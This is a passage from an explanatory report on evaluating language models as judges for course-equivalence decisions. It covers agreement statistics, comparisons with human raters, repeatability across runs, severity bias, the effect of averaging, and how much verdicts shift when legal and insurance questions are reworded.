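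With only fifteen answers, the 95% confidence intervals for alpha are wide, running from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models. The split comes from three disputed answers, all to a single question. Without them, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Other examiners or questions would give different values.

Experts can disagree substantially even when they grade against a model solution. In a study by Fan and colleagues, experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 by how much of a model solution it reproduced, a task close to similarity scoring. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.49. Two experts differed by 1.95 points on average. If the cutoff were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a gap of that size would put two experts on opposite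 sides of it for about 20% of the answers. The two experts with the highest correlation, 0.75, also had the largest average gap, 2.14 points, probably because one graded more severely than the other.

### Agreement among models

Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if the raters' errors are largely independent. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may well make the same errors. The prompt can also increase agreement. When the Thai researchers withheld the official answer from the prompt, alpha among the three selected models fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

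The way an institution chooses its judge can strengthen this effect. If it picks the model that agrees best with a three-member panel, and two members share a view, it will usually pass over a model that takes the third member's view. Polling several models, discussed later as a remedy for close cases, would not have recovered examiner A's reading either.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in another task that is not similarity scoring. Three senior law students and three models rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analysed European Court of Human Rights cases, using the court's own reasoning as the reference. Alpha was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. Yet each model's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, so the models apparently shared a standard that differed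 from the students'.

The weak correlation is only partly due to the models, because no judge can closely match the average score of people who barely agree on the exact score. But a reader who saw only the figure of 0.41 would have rated the models above the students.

### How 97% agreement can give a kappa of 0.14

The law students also recorded whether each of four standard steps of legal analysis appeared in GPT-5.4's answers. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14.

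Both figures are correct. GPT-5.4 rarely left out a step, and the students marked steps as present about 98% of the time. Two people who answered "present" at random at that rate would agree on about 96.4% of the steps. The observed agreement was 96.9% before rounding, so kappa is (0.969 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or 0.14. If half of the steps had been missing, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.94.

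Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact, and it is not evidence that the students rated carelessly. But it does reflect a limit of the data, because so few steps were missing that we cannot tell from the ratings whether the students would reliably notice one.

A university that approves nearly all applications has the same problem. Its staff may agree on 97% of them and still disagree about most refusals. Along with kappa, it should report how often a second rater refused the applications that the first refused. Sampling near the cutoff helps here too, because it makes the numbers of approvals and refusals more equal.

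### As good as another rater

Researchers often consider a judge good enough once it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is fairer than requiring perfect agreement, which no person achieves either. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this standard to 54 models that compared answers with a reference answer. Three people had rated each of the 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between two people was 0.801. The top tier included 27 of the models, of which 23 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other and four agreed with people even more closely.

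A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose each person's score is a shared standard plus a personal error with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two people's scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, because it contains both errors. If a judge always gave the shared standard, its difference from each person would have a standard deviation of only s. A judge that agrees with people only as much as they agree with each other may therefore have errors as large as one person's. That is not always good enough, because one person can be as strict or as lenient as the professors at the extremes of the transfer panel.

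Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the standard into a statistical test. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and measures the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the remaining raters as the omitted person is, and the share on which the omitted person is at least as close as the judge. Researchers can add a small allowance to the judge's share because the judge costs less than a person. The judge passes if, for at least half of the raters, its share plus the allowance exceeds the person's share by a statistically significant margin.

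Fan and colleagues used this test without any allowance. Their judge, which took the lowest of three models' scores, beat each of the three legal experts on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. But when they examined four models individually, the largest gaps between models and people were on the answers that the experts disagreed about.

A judge can pass such a test and still do badly near the cutoff, because the test averages over all items. Suppose 90% of applications are clear and 10% are close to the cutoff. Two members of staff agree on 99% of the clear applications and 80% of the close ones, or 97.1% overall. A judge that agrees with staff on every clear application but only 71% of the close ones also reaches 97.1%, because there are nine times as many clear applications.

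The average can also hide a minority view. In *AltRA-Test*, a newer test by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), the judge's rating replaces one person's rating on each item, and the judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each combination. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, and warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters.

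The Thai scores illustrate the warning. Alpha among the three examiners was 0.36. It rises to 0.72 if Claude 4.6 Opus replaces examiner A, to 0.39 if it replaces B, and to 0.44 if it replaces C. By this measure, Claude improves the panel whichever examiner leaves, yet it never gives examiner A's reading of the disputed answers. (Fifteen answers would be too few for the formal test, which often needs about 100.)

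Requiring a model to agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other is reasonable when the raters interpret the rule the same way and the test cases resemble those the model will decide. Even then, replacing a group of people with one model changes who the errors affect. A model as strict as one severe professor would affect every applicant, not just the students whose applications that professor reads.

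A university can check the standard where it matters by using only sampled pairs near the cutoff. It should compare how often the judge agrees with each rater and how often the raters agree with each other on these pairs, and count the judge's false accepts and false rejects separately. If the judge differs from the majority on 25 pairs and 20 of those are false accepts, it is too lenient at that cutoff, even if a typical member of staff would also differ on 25. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 close pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and halving that margin takes about 400 pairs.

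## Repeating the same judgment

A comparison with staff uses one score from the judge for each pair of courses, but the judge might have scored the same pair differently a minute later. The university can measure this variation by sending the judge the same input many times. This test needs no human ratings, so the university can run it before the expensive comparison with staff.

### Running the test

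The input has to be identical down to the last character, including the order of the two texts. The model version, temperature and amount of reasoning should match those the university will use for real applications. The software must also not reuse earlier replies stored in a cache, since those never change. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched caching off before repeating any judgments and recommend at least three independent runs.

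Spreading the runs over several days is worthwhile. Yorke made all the repeated runs on one day with a fixed model version, so a model update cannot explain the changed verdicts. A university that uses a judge all year is also exposed to changes over time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may release a new version under the same model name without saying so. If runs from different days disagree more than runs from the same day, something besides ordinary noise has probably changed.

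The record should have a row for each case and a column for each run, with both the score and the verdict. Scores are more informative than verdicts. With a cutoff of 80, a pair that scores 81, 88 and 84 and a pair that scores 97, 98 and 97 have both passed three times, but only the first is at much risk of failing the next run.

Two runs per pair are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. The university squares the difference between the two scores for each pair, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. If the average squared difference is 32, the standard deviation of a single score is √16, or 4 points. This figure covers the whole sample, but scores may be noisier for some kinds of course than for others. Pairs that score within about two standard deviations of the cutoff are therefore worth running more times, perhaps 20 each.

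### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the draw towards the more probable tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. Suppose the first digit of a score is 8 with a probability of 60% and 7 with a probability of 40%. The score then starts with a 7 in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and 31% of runs at 0.5. At 0, it should never start with a 7.

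A repeated judgment can still change because the probabilities themselves shift slightly from run to run. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01.

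The order of addition depends on what else the server is doing. Servers process requests from many users together in batches to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the program on the chip splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a user's request lands in a different batch each time. Rounding alone would not make the answers vary, since the same batch can give the same result repeatedly.

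According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these shifts usually affect only the last digits of a probability, and they change the output only where two tokens are almost equally likely. But a judge that writes a page of reasoning may reach many such points, and a single different word can change the rest of the explanation and then the score.

Yorke's results fit this account. With criteria that put accuracy first, 19.3% of verdicts changed between two runs when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and 2.0% changed when it gave only the verdict. Yorke measured repeatability, not accuracy, so this isn't a good reason to drop the reasoning. Under the default criteria, the judge that gave only a verdict also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Because of these differences, a university has to repeat this test whenever it changes its prompt.

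Institutions that run a model on their own machines can use software that gives identical results regardless of how requests are batched. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider for this, and some providers don't offer temperature 0. Rao and Callison-Burch had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 1.0, the only setting available.

### Five hundred legal questions, twenty times each

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran an early large test of repeatability in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They based their questions on 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. A model summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models from 2024 which party should win, sending each question to each model 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of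 the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

These questions were about who should win, not how similar two texts are, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose them because experienced judges had disagreed. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models in published work. The percentages therefore describe older models and don't indicate how often a current model would reverse its judgment about two courses.

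Two of the other findings are more likely to carry over. First, a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem, as with the clustered scores in the Thai bar-exam study. Second, the models were inconsistent on largely different questions, so a list of one model's inconsistent answers is a poor guide to another's. All three were inconsistent on 24 questions, though, which is more than the 11.5 or so expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated.

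The headline percentages count every question with at least one dissenting answer, so a split of 19 to 1 counts the same as a split of 10 to 10. Two runs picked at random disagree 10% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. The percentages are therefore higher than the share of verdicts that would change on a second run. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions with splits close to 19 to 1.

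The percentages also depend on the number of runs. If a judge reaches the less common verdict on a case 5% of the time, the chance that 20 runs all give the more common verdict is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Number of runs | Chance that the case looks unanimous |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | 5% |

If 20 repeated judgments all give the same verdict, the other verdict could still occur up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. This is another reason to keep the scores. If all 20 scores fell between 90 and 96, the verdict is very unlikely to change at a cutoff of 80, which the 20 passes alone could not establish.

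### Short answers and essays

Some kinds of judgment are much more repeatable than others. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark each of 1,151 answers to short physics questions five times at temperature 0. Between 89% and 93% of the answers got the same mark every time, depending on whether the prompt included a correct solution, a false one or none. Most of the others varied by a single mark. Raising the temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference.

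The same model also marked 60 scripts of five short essays each, six times at temperature 0. No script got the same total in all six runs. The totals had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts' totals varied by as much as 15 marks.

This contrast is partly arithmetic. Most of the short answers were worth only one or two marks, so their scores had little room to vary, while a script's total is the sum of five marks out of 20. A change in that total changes the verdict only if it crosses the pass mark.

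An overall similarity score from 0 to 100 looks more like the essay totals, and a checklist of whether a course covers each required outcome more like the short answers. If the pattern holds for similarity, a model's judgments on individual checklist items should be more consistent across repeats than its overall scores. However, Yeadon and colleagues did not test similarity, and they ran the repeats with only one model.

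DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the scripts in much the same order across runs, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Its ranking barely correlated with the human one, averaging 0.15 without a marking scheme and −0.03 with one. However, the five human markers hardly agreed with one another either (0.05).

### An average that hides a few coin flips

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. There were 29 questions, and each model judged each of them 50 times. On average, about 14% of runs departed from the most common verdict on their question. As in the smaller trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average combined stable and unstable cases, and the medians were only 4% and 6%. Roughly three questions in ten got the same verdict all 50 times. On eight of the 29, more than a fifth of the runs departed from the most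 common verdict, and on one question 56% did. (A figure above 50% is possible because the models could also call a tie.)

This flip rate is lower than the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 10 of 50 runs give the minority verdict, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs picked at random disagree about a third of the time. Studies use the same name for both measures, so a university that compares its own figure with a published one has to check which measure the study used.

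Some of the flips came from changes in answer order rather than failures of repeatability. Yagubyan randomly varied which answer came first, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the first one. The main runs also used temperature 1; at temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although one question still reached 50%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes the test harder than a typical benchmark but perhaps no harder than judging a university's disputed applications.

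The same two models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to similarity scoring. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, equivalent to 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale. If a university's judge were that noisy, its verdicts would change more often than in the earlier examples, where the standard deviation was 4.

### Judges that repeat the same mistake

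Larger and newer models give consistent verdicts when they repeat a judgment. Norman and colleagues ran judges at least three times at temperature 0 on 350 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair objectively better. The table shows three models from early 2026 and one small model from 2025. All four ran with built-in reasoning off or very short, so the figures may differ when it is fully on.

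| Judge | Alpha between runs | Verdicts that change when the two answers swap places | Kappa with the correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the four models and by far the least accurate. More than a third of its verdicts depended on which answer came first, and it made the same error on every run. A repeat test cannot detect this error because the order of the answers stays the same.

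The same is true of severity, which matters more when there is a cutoff. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the severity of twelve models after registering the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The task was essay grading rather than similarity scoring. The models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7.

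Nine of the twelve judges met the usual standard for consistency in a single run, with at least 80% of the variance in their scores coming from differences between essays and the rest from noise. The other three met it when two runs were averaged. But the judges' average scores were very different. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, even though their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53.

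Trained raters' average scores differ much less than models' do. On four sets of English essays that two trained raters had marked, the raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. On the same essays, the highest and lowest averages among eleven models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set.

A severe judge can reject most of the people it should accept. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays an average of 148 points below the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all the essays in the set when the human scores would have passed them. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay, so it is uncertain exactly how far the judges' scores are from those of a proper panel. The 219-point spread between the judges does not depend on the human scores.

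Changing the temperature does not remove severity. When Sunkavalli reran eleven of the models at temperature 0, no model's average moved by more than 9 points, although much of the variation between runs disappeared. Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the English sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another set the pattern was reversed. An eligibility rule therefore depends on how severe the judge is near the cutoff.

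Sunkavalli also had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at intervals during the study. A university could likewise keep a fixed set of course pairs and rescore it on a schedule. This would show whether severity had shifted, for instance after the provider replaced the model, but it would not measure severity itself.

### What averaging removes

If the errors of separate runs are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one score. Averaging four runs therefore halves the noise, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter, but neither changes how severe the model's scores are on average.

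Suppose a pair of courses deserves a 78 and the cutoff is 80, so the pair should fail. A lenient judge scores it 4 points too high on average, at 82, with a standard deviation of 4. The mean score is half a standard deviation above the cutoff, so the pair passes on 69% of single runs. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 1. The mean is then two standard deviations above the cutoff, so the pair passes 98% of the time.

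| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Lenient judge passes the pair | Unbiased judge passes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 16 | 1 | 98% | 2% |

Averaging repeated judgments nearly eliminates the false accept when the judge is unbiased, but makes it nearly certain when the judge is lenient, because repetition, as Sunkavalli puts it, "sharpens a biased estimate".

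Averaging reduced the error in the essay scores very little because most of the error came from severity. The average of three scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error (the root mean square) of 243 points. If its noise was about the same as the other models', the typical error would have been about 246 points with a single run and about 242 with an unlimited number of runs.

Averaging helps more when a judge is noisy and roughly unbiased. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models decide whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles. A majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. When the models always chose the most probable token, which hid the variation between runs, they were slightly less accurate than an average single run.

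However, the gains from extra runs shrink quickly, and they are smallest for unstable questions, where a university needs them most. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 87% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 raised it to 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 did not reach 95%. These figures measure only how many runs it takes to find the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

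Averaging makes verdicts more consistent even when the judge is biased. If two students apply with the course that deserves a 78, and the lenient judge scores each application once, they get different verdicts 43% of the time. With 16 runs for each application, this falls to about 4%. The university would treat the two students alike, but in most cases it would give both credit that the course does not deserve.

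## Testing reworded questions on legal texts

A model that gives the same verdict on every run may still reverse it when someone rewords the question. For example, a university can ask whether a completed course covers a required outcome or whether the course leaves it out, and both questions should lead to the same decision about credit. Much of the evidence on rewording comes from legal texts, because lawyers already disagree about whether courts should consult language models. These experiments mostly test how models apply a contract term to facts, not how they judge the similarity of two texts. They are still useful here because they test yes-or-no verdicts, and a cutoff turns a similarity score into a yes-or-no verdict.

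### Building the set of questions

A test of prompt sensitivity needs several versions of one question that differ in form but not in meaning. The simplest changes reorder the answers, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or swap the options "A. Covered" and "B. Not covered". Another version negates the question ("Does the course fail to cover the outcome?"). A version that invites agreement ("Do you agree that the course covers the outcome?") is worth testing because models sometimes lean towards agreeing. Paraphrases change the main words, as in "Does the course teach what this outcome requires?"

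Paraphrases need the most care because they can change the rule by accident. A course can mention a topic without teaching it, so a version with "mentions" is more lenient than one with "teaches". Someone who has not seen any results should read all the versions and remove those that have a different meaning. Changing the definition of similarity, as Aksoy and colleagues did, is a separate test.

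Giving the judge a role also changes more than the wording of the question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on how readily models would break a contract. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised this tendency by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no effect on GPT-5, which was already at the top of the scale.

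The university should fix the set of versions before it sees any verdicts. If staff can drop versions afterwards, they can make almost any judge look consistent. They should also write down which version they will use for real applications and how many changed verdicts they would accept.

A program has to translate each answer into "eligible" or "ineligible" before comparing the verdicts, because "no" means eligible when the question is negated. The university should then count changes case by case, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall pass rate.

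Testing more versions of the question increases the share of cases with at least one changed verdict, as adding repeated runs does, so the university should also report how often two versions produce different verdicts.

Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording, so the university also needs to send one version repeatedly. If the verdicts differ in 4% of cases when the same wording is sent twice and in 10% when two different wordings are sent, the rewording accounts for roughly six percentage points.

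### Nine questions about one insurance claim

US judges often interpret a legal term by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can answer such questions consistently. They used 138 scenarios that other researchers had based on real insurance policies. More than 1,300 people had already said whether the policy covered the claim, giving about 30 answers per scenario.

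In one example, which resembles a real case, John has insurance for his "landscaping" work, installs an in-ground trampoline, and later has to pay for a child's injuries. The table lists the nine ways of asking whether the policy covers him. The last column shows how often, across all models and scenarios, each version led to a different verdict from the majority of the nine.

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Differs from the majority |
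|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| A. Not covered; B. Covered | B | 24% |
| A. Covered; B. Not covered | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

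Fifteen models answered all nine versions for all 138 scenarios, which makes 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The model gave the same verdict on every version in only nine of these combinations. Five of the nine were from GPT-4. Three more were from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that answered "not covered" to the plain yes/no question in all 138 scenarios, so its consistency in those three may have little to do with the claims.

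Twelve of the 15 models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Seven had no training in following instructions, the GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and none reasoned before answering. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models to test the idea that training on a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. Their results are strong evidence against that idea, but only weak evidence about current models used as judges.

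The figure of nine in 2,070 also understates GPT-4's consistency. In 120 of the 138 scenarios, seven or eight of its nine verdicts were the same. Its verdicts on two randomly chosen versions differed 31% of the time. Without the four versions that most often differed from the majority, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all five remaining versions in 92 scenarios, and its verdicts on two randomly chosen versions differed 14% of the time.

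The 14% seems more relevant to a university than the 31%, because a university can avoid asking a judge whether it disagrees that a course does not cover an outcome. People find such questions hard too, though the human participants answered only one version, so we don't know how often they would have changed their verdicts. But 14% is still about one verdict in seven, and a careful member of staff could easily have written any of the five simpler versions.

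Consistency across the five versions is weak evidence of accuracy. The most consistent model, a Llama with only 1 billion parameters, gave the same verdict on all five versions in 109 scenarios. But it answered "covered" to every plain yes/no question, and its answers were almost unrelated to people's.

GPT-4 matched people best when it answered the plain yes/no question. Its score for each scenario was the probability it gave to "covered" minus the probability it gave to "not covered". A straight line based on this score explained 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered" (an R-squared of 0.60). With the best cutoff between the two verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

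However, the 83% depends on a threshold that Purushothama and colleagues fitted to the human answers. A difference above zero would normally mean "covered", but the fitted threshold was −0.25. GPT-4's answers were therefore slightly too strict, since people tended to say "covered" when the difference was just below zero. A user without human answers would not know where to set the threshold. The 83% was also measured on the same 138 scenarios used to fit the threshold, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

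Some mismatches may come from the question rather than the model. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people said it covered the damage, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". But GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. The people had no such hint and may have thought paint isn't water.

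### Reading a verdict from its first word

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the way researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompts each. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options and ignoring its written answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

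This objection could apply to the insurance study, which took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word. But Purushothama and colleagues also read the full answers that one model, the untuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave to all nine versions. The first-word verdict differed from the full answer in only about 1% of cases, and another 2% of answers were unclear or gave no verdict. This model never gave the same verdict on all nine versions of a scenario. Even if every doubtful answer had been misread, correcting them could have removed the disagreement in at most about 20 of the 138 scenarios, so scoring explains little of the inconsistency for this model.

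Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, some prompts produced correct answers and others did not, and that share rose to 48% for the hardest science questions.

Misread answers should be rare if a university asks for a plain "yes" or "no", but a student can still lose credit because the program misread the judge's correct answer. Staff should therefore read a sample of full answers, especially those where the verdict changed.

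Reasoning may make a model much less sensitive to how a question is worded. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human answers to similar scenarios. When GPT-5 reasoned, it was fairly consistent across rewordings, but its answers still did not match people's well. If this is typical of newer models, a rewording test will detect fewer of a judge's errors than it used to, and it will be more important to compare the judge's answers with people's.

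Irrelevant features other than the wording of a question can still influence models that reason. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some that reason, on constitutional arguments. Features with no logical bearing on the arguments strongly influenced the models, which labelled less than 70% of the arguments correctly. The experiment changed the arguments rather than the questions, so it doesn't contradict the finding about reworded questions.

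### The dispute over models in court

The trampoline scenario comes from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which a US federal appeals court decided for the insurer in May 2024. Pillsbury's *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation* explains that the result depended on a peculiarity of Alabama law. But in a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom considered whether language models could help establish what "landscaping" means. He argued that they might capture how people ordinarily use words because their training text ranges from novels to gossip magazines and comment threads. In a later case, he described their role as "auxiliary", alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

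The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already proposed using models to interpret contracts. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from their article. He concluded that the models' judgments depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Waldon and colleagues edited Newsom's questions until the models gave the opposite answer. Someone who wants a particular answer may therefore be able to get it, but the experiment doesn't measure how common such reversals are, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

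Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply in *Generative Gap Filling* that Choi reported how widely the models' judgments varied but not how often the verdict changed. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one scenario, at most 3.0% in another, and 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two scenarios, it changed on 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%.

These figures seem to support both sides. The wording hardly mattered in three scenarios, but in the other two the verdicts split almost evenly. Repeating an identical question also changed the verdict mostly in a few cases. All five scenarios come from hard appeals, so the figures are weak evidence about routine disputes. A university needs to know which of its own cases resemble the two scenarios with split verdicts.

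The scoring method may matter more in Choi's experiment than in the insurance study. He measured the models' confidence in two ways. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that in one scenario the verdict changed on at least 28% of paraphrases by one measure and at most 3.5% by the other. They also object that the models could not reason before answering.

The comparison with people is less convincing. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the three models' answers were 20 to 24 points from it. This suggests the models were about as close to the average as a typical person, but it does not show how often people would change their verdicts if someone reworded the question.

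In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise a different objection, that even a perfectly consistent model may not measure what a legal text means. To answer it, Arbel and Hoffman removed terms from real contracts and asked people and models to predict them, so that the answers could be checked against the originals. Ordinary people got about half right, practising lawyers 59% and models 88%, and different models and prompts mostly led to the same answer. But when the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time. Many of a university's disputed courses are probably unusual, so 60% may be a better estimate of a model's accuracy on them.

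The two sides also interpret similar accuracy figures differently. Purushothama and colleagues cite a study by Eric Martínez in which GPT-4 matched the majority of ordinary people on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is. Which view is right depends on how often the people the model would replace make the same errors.

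A model and a person can lean the same way on a question and still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' answers were mostly within the range of human answers but varied less. They were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 of the questions, though the difference was extreme on only four. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. A university with a cutoff relies on the actual ratings. Arbel notes in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) that policymakers would probably do the same, whereas earlier studies checked whether models and people shift in the same direction.

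### Ninety prompts for judging relevance

All the versions in the insurance study came from one research team. In practice, different staff may write quite different prompts for the same task. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 search researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. All received the same guidelines. Each wrote one prompt for a yes-or-no verdict, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable.

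Three models then used the prompts to judge passages that professional assessors had graded. For yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors (kappa) averaged 0.43 with the model-written prompts and 0.27 with the human-written ones. Agreement varied far more among the human-written prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with about 0.05 for the model-written ones.

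People used more varied wording than the models did, which may be why their prompts gave more varied results. A university that has a model generate all its paraphrases may therefore underestimate prompt sensitivity. It would do better to ask several staff members to write the question independently and add their versions to the set.

Some of the variation may reflect real differences in meaning, since two experts can follow the same guidelines and still describe relevance differently. An existing prompt called UMBRELA, which splits relevance into narrower aspects, did well with all three models. This supports the earlier advice to say exactly what counts as similar.

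It's less clear which type of judgment is most sensitive to the prompt. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grades depend on the prompt more than yes-or-no verdicts do. But for the human-written prompts, they report a higher variance in kappa for yes-or-no verdicts with all three models. The models' grades agreed poorly with the assessors' under almost every prompt, so kappa for grades had little room to vary. Neither result shows how often the verdict on an individual passage changed.

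### Which verdicts switch

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) provide more recent evidence on individual verdicts. They gave ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a set of 600 difficult questions, each with a correct answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to decide whether each candidate answer was correct. This task is closer to similarity scoring than the insurance task is, since it largely means checking whether two answers agree.

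The researchers combined the ten models with three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 designs. The switch rate is the share of verdicts that change when only one of these choices changes.

| What changes | All 600 items | 124 items with 90–99% agreement among designs | 47 items with less than 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the prompt | 2.5% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
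| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

The 47 ambiguous items made up 8% of the set but accounted for over half of the switches between prompts. This is partly true by definition, because the groups were based on how often the same judges disagreed. A university could avoid this circularity by having staff identify the difficult cases before it runs the judge.

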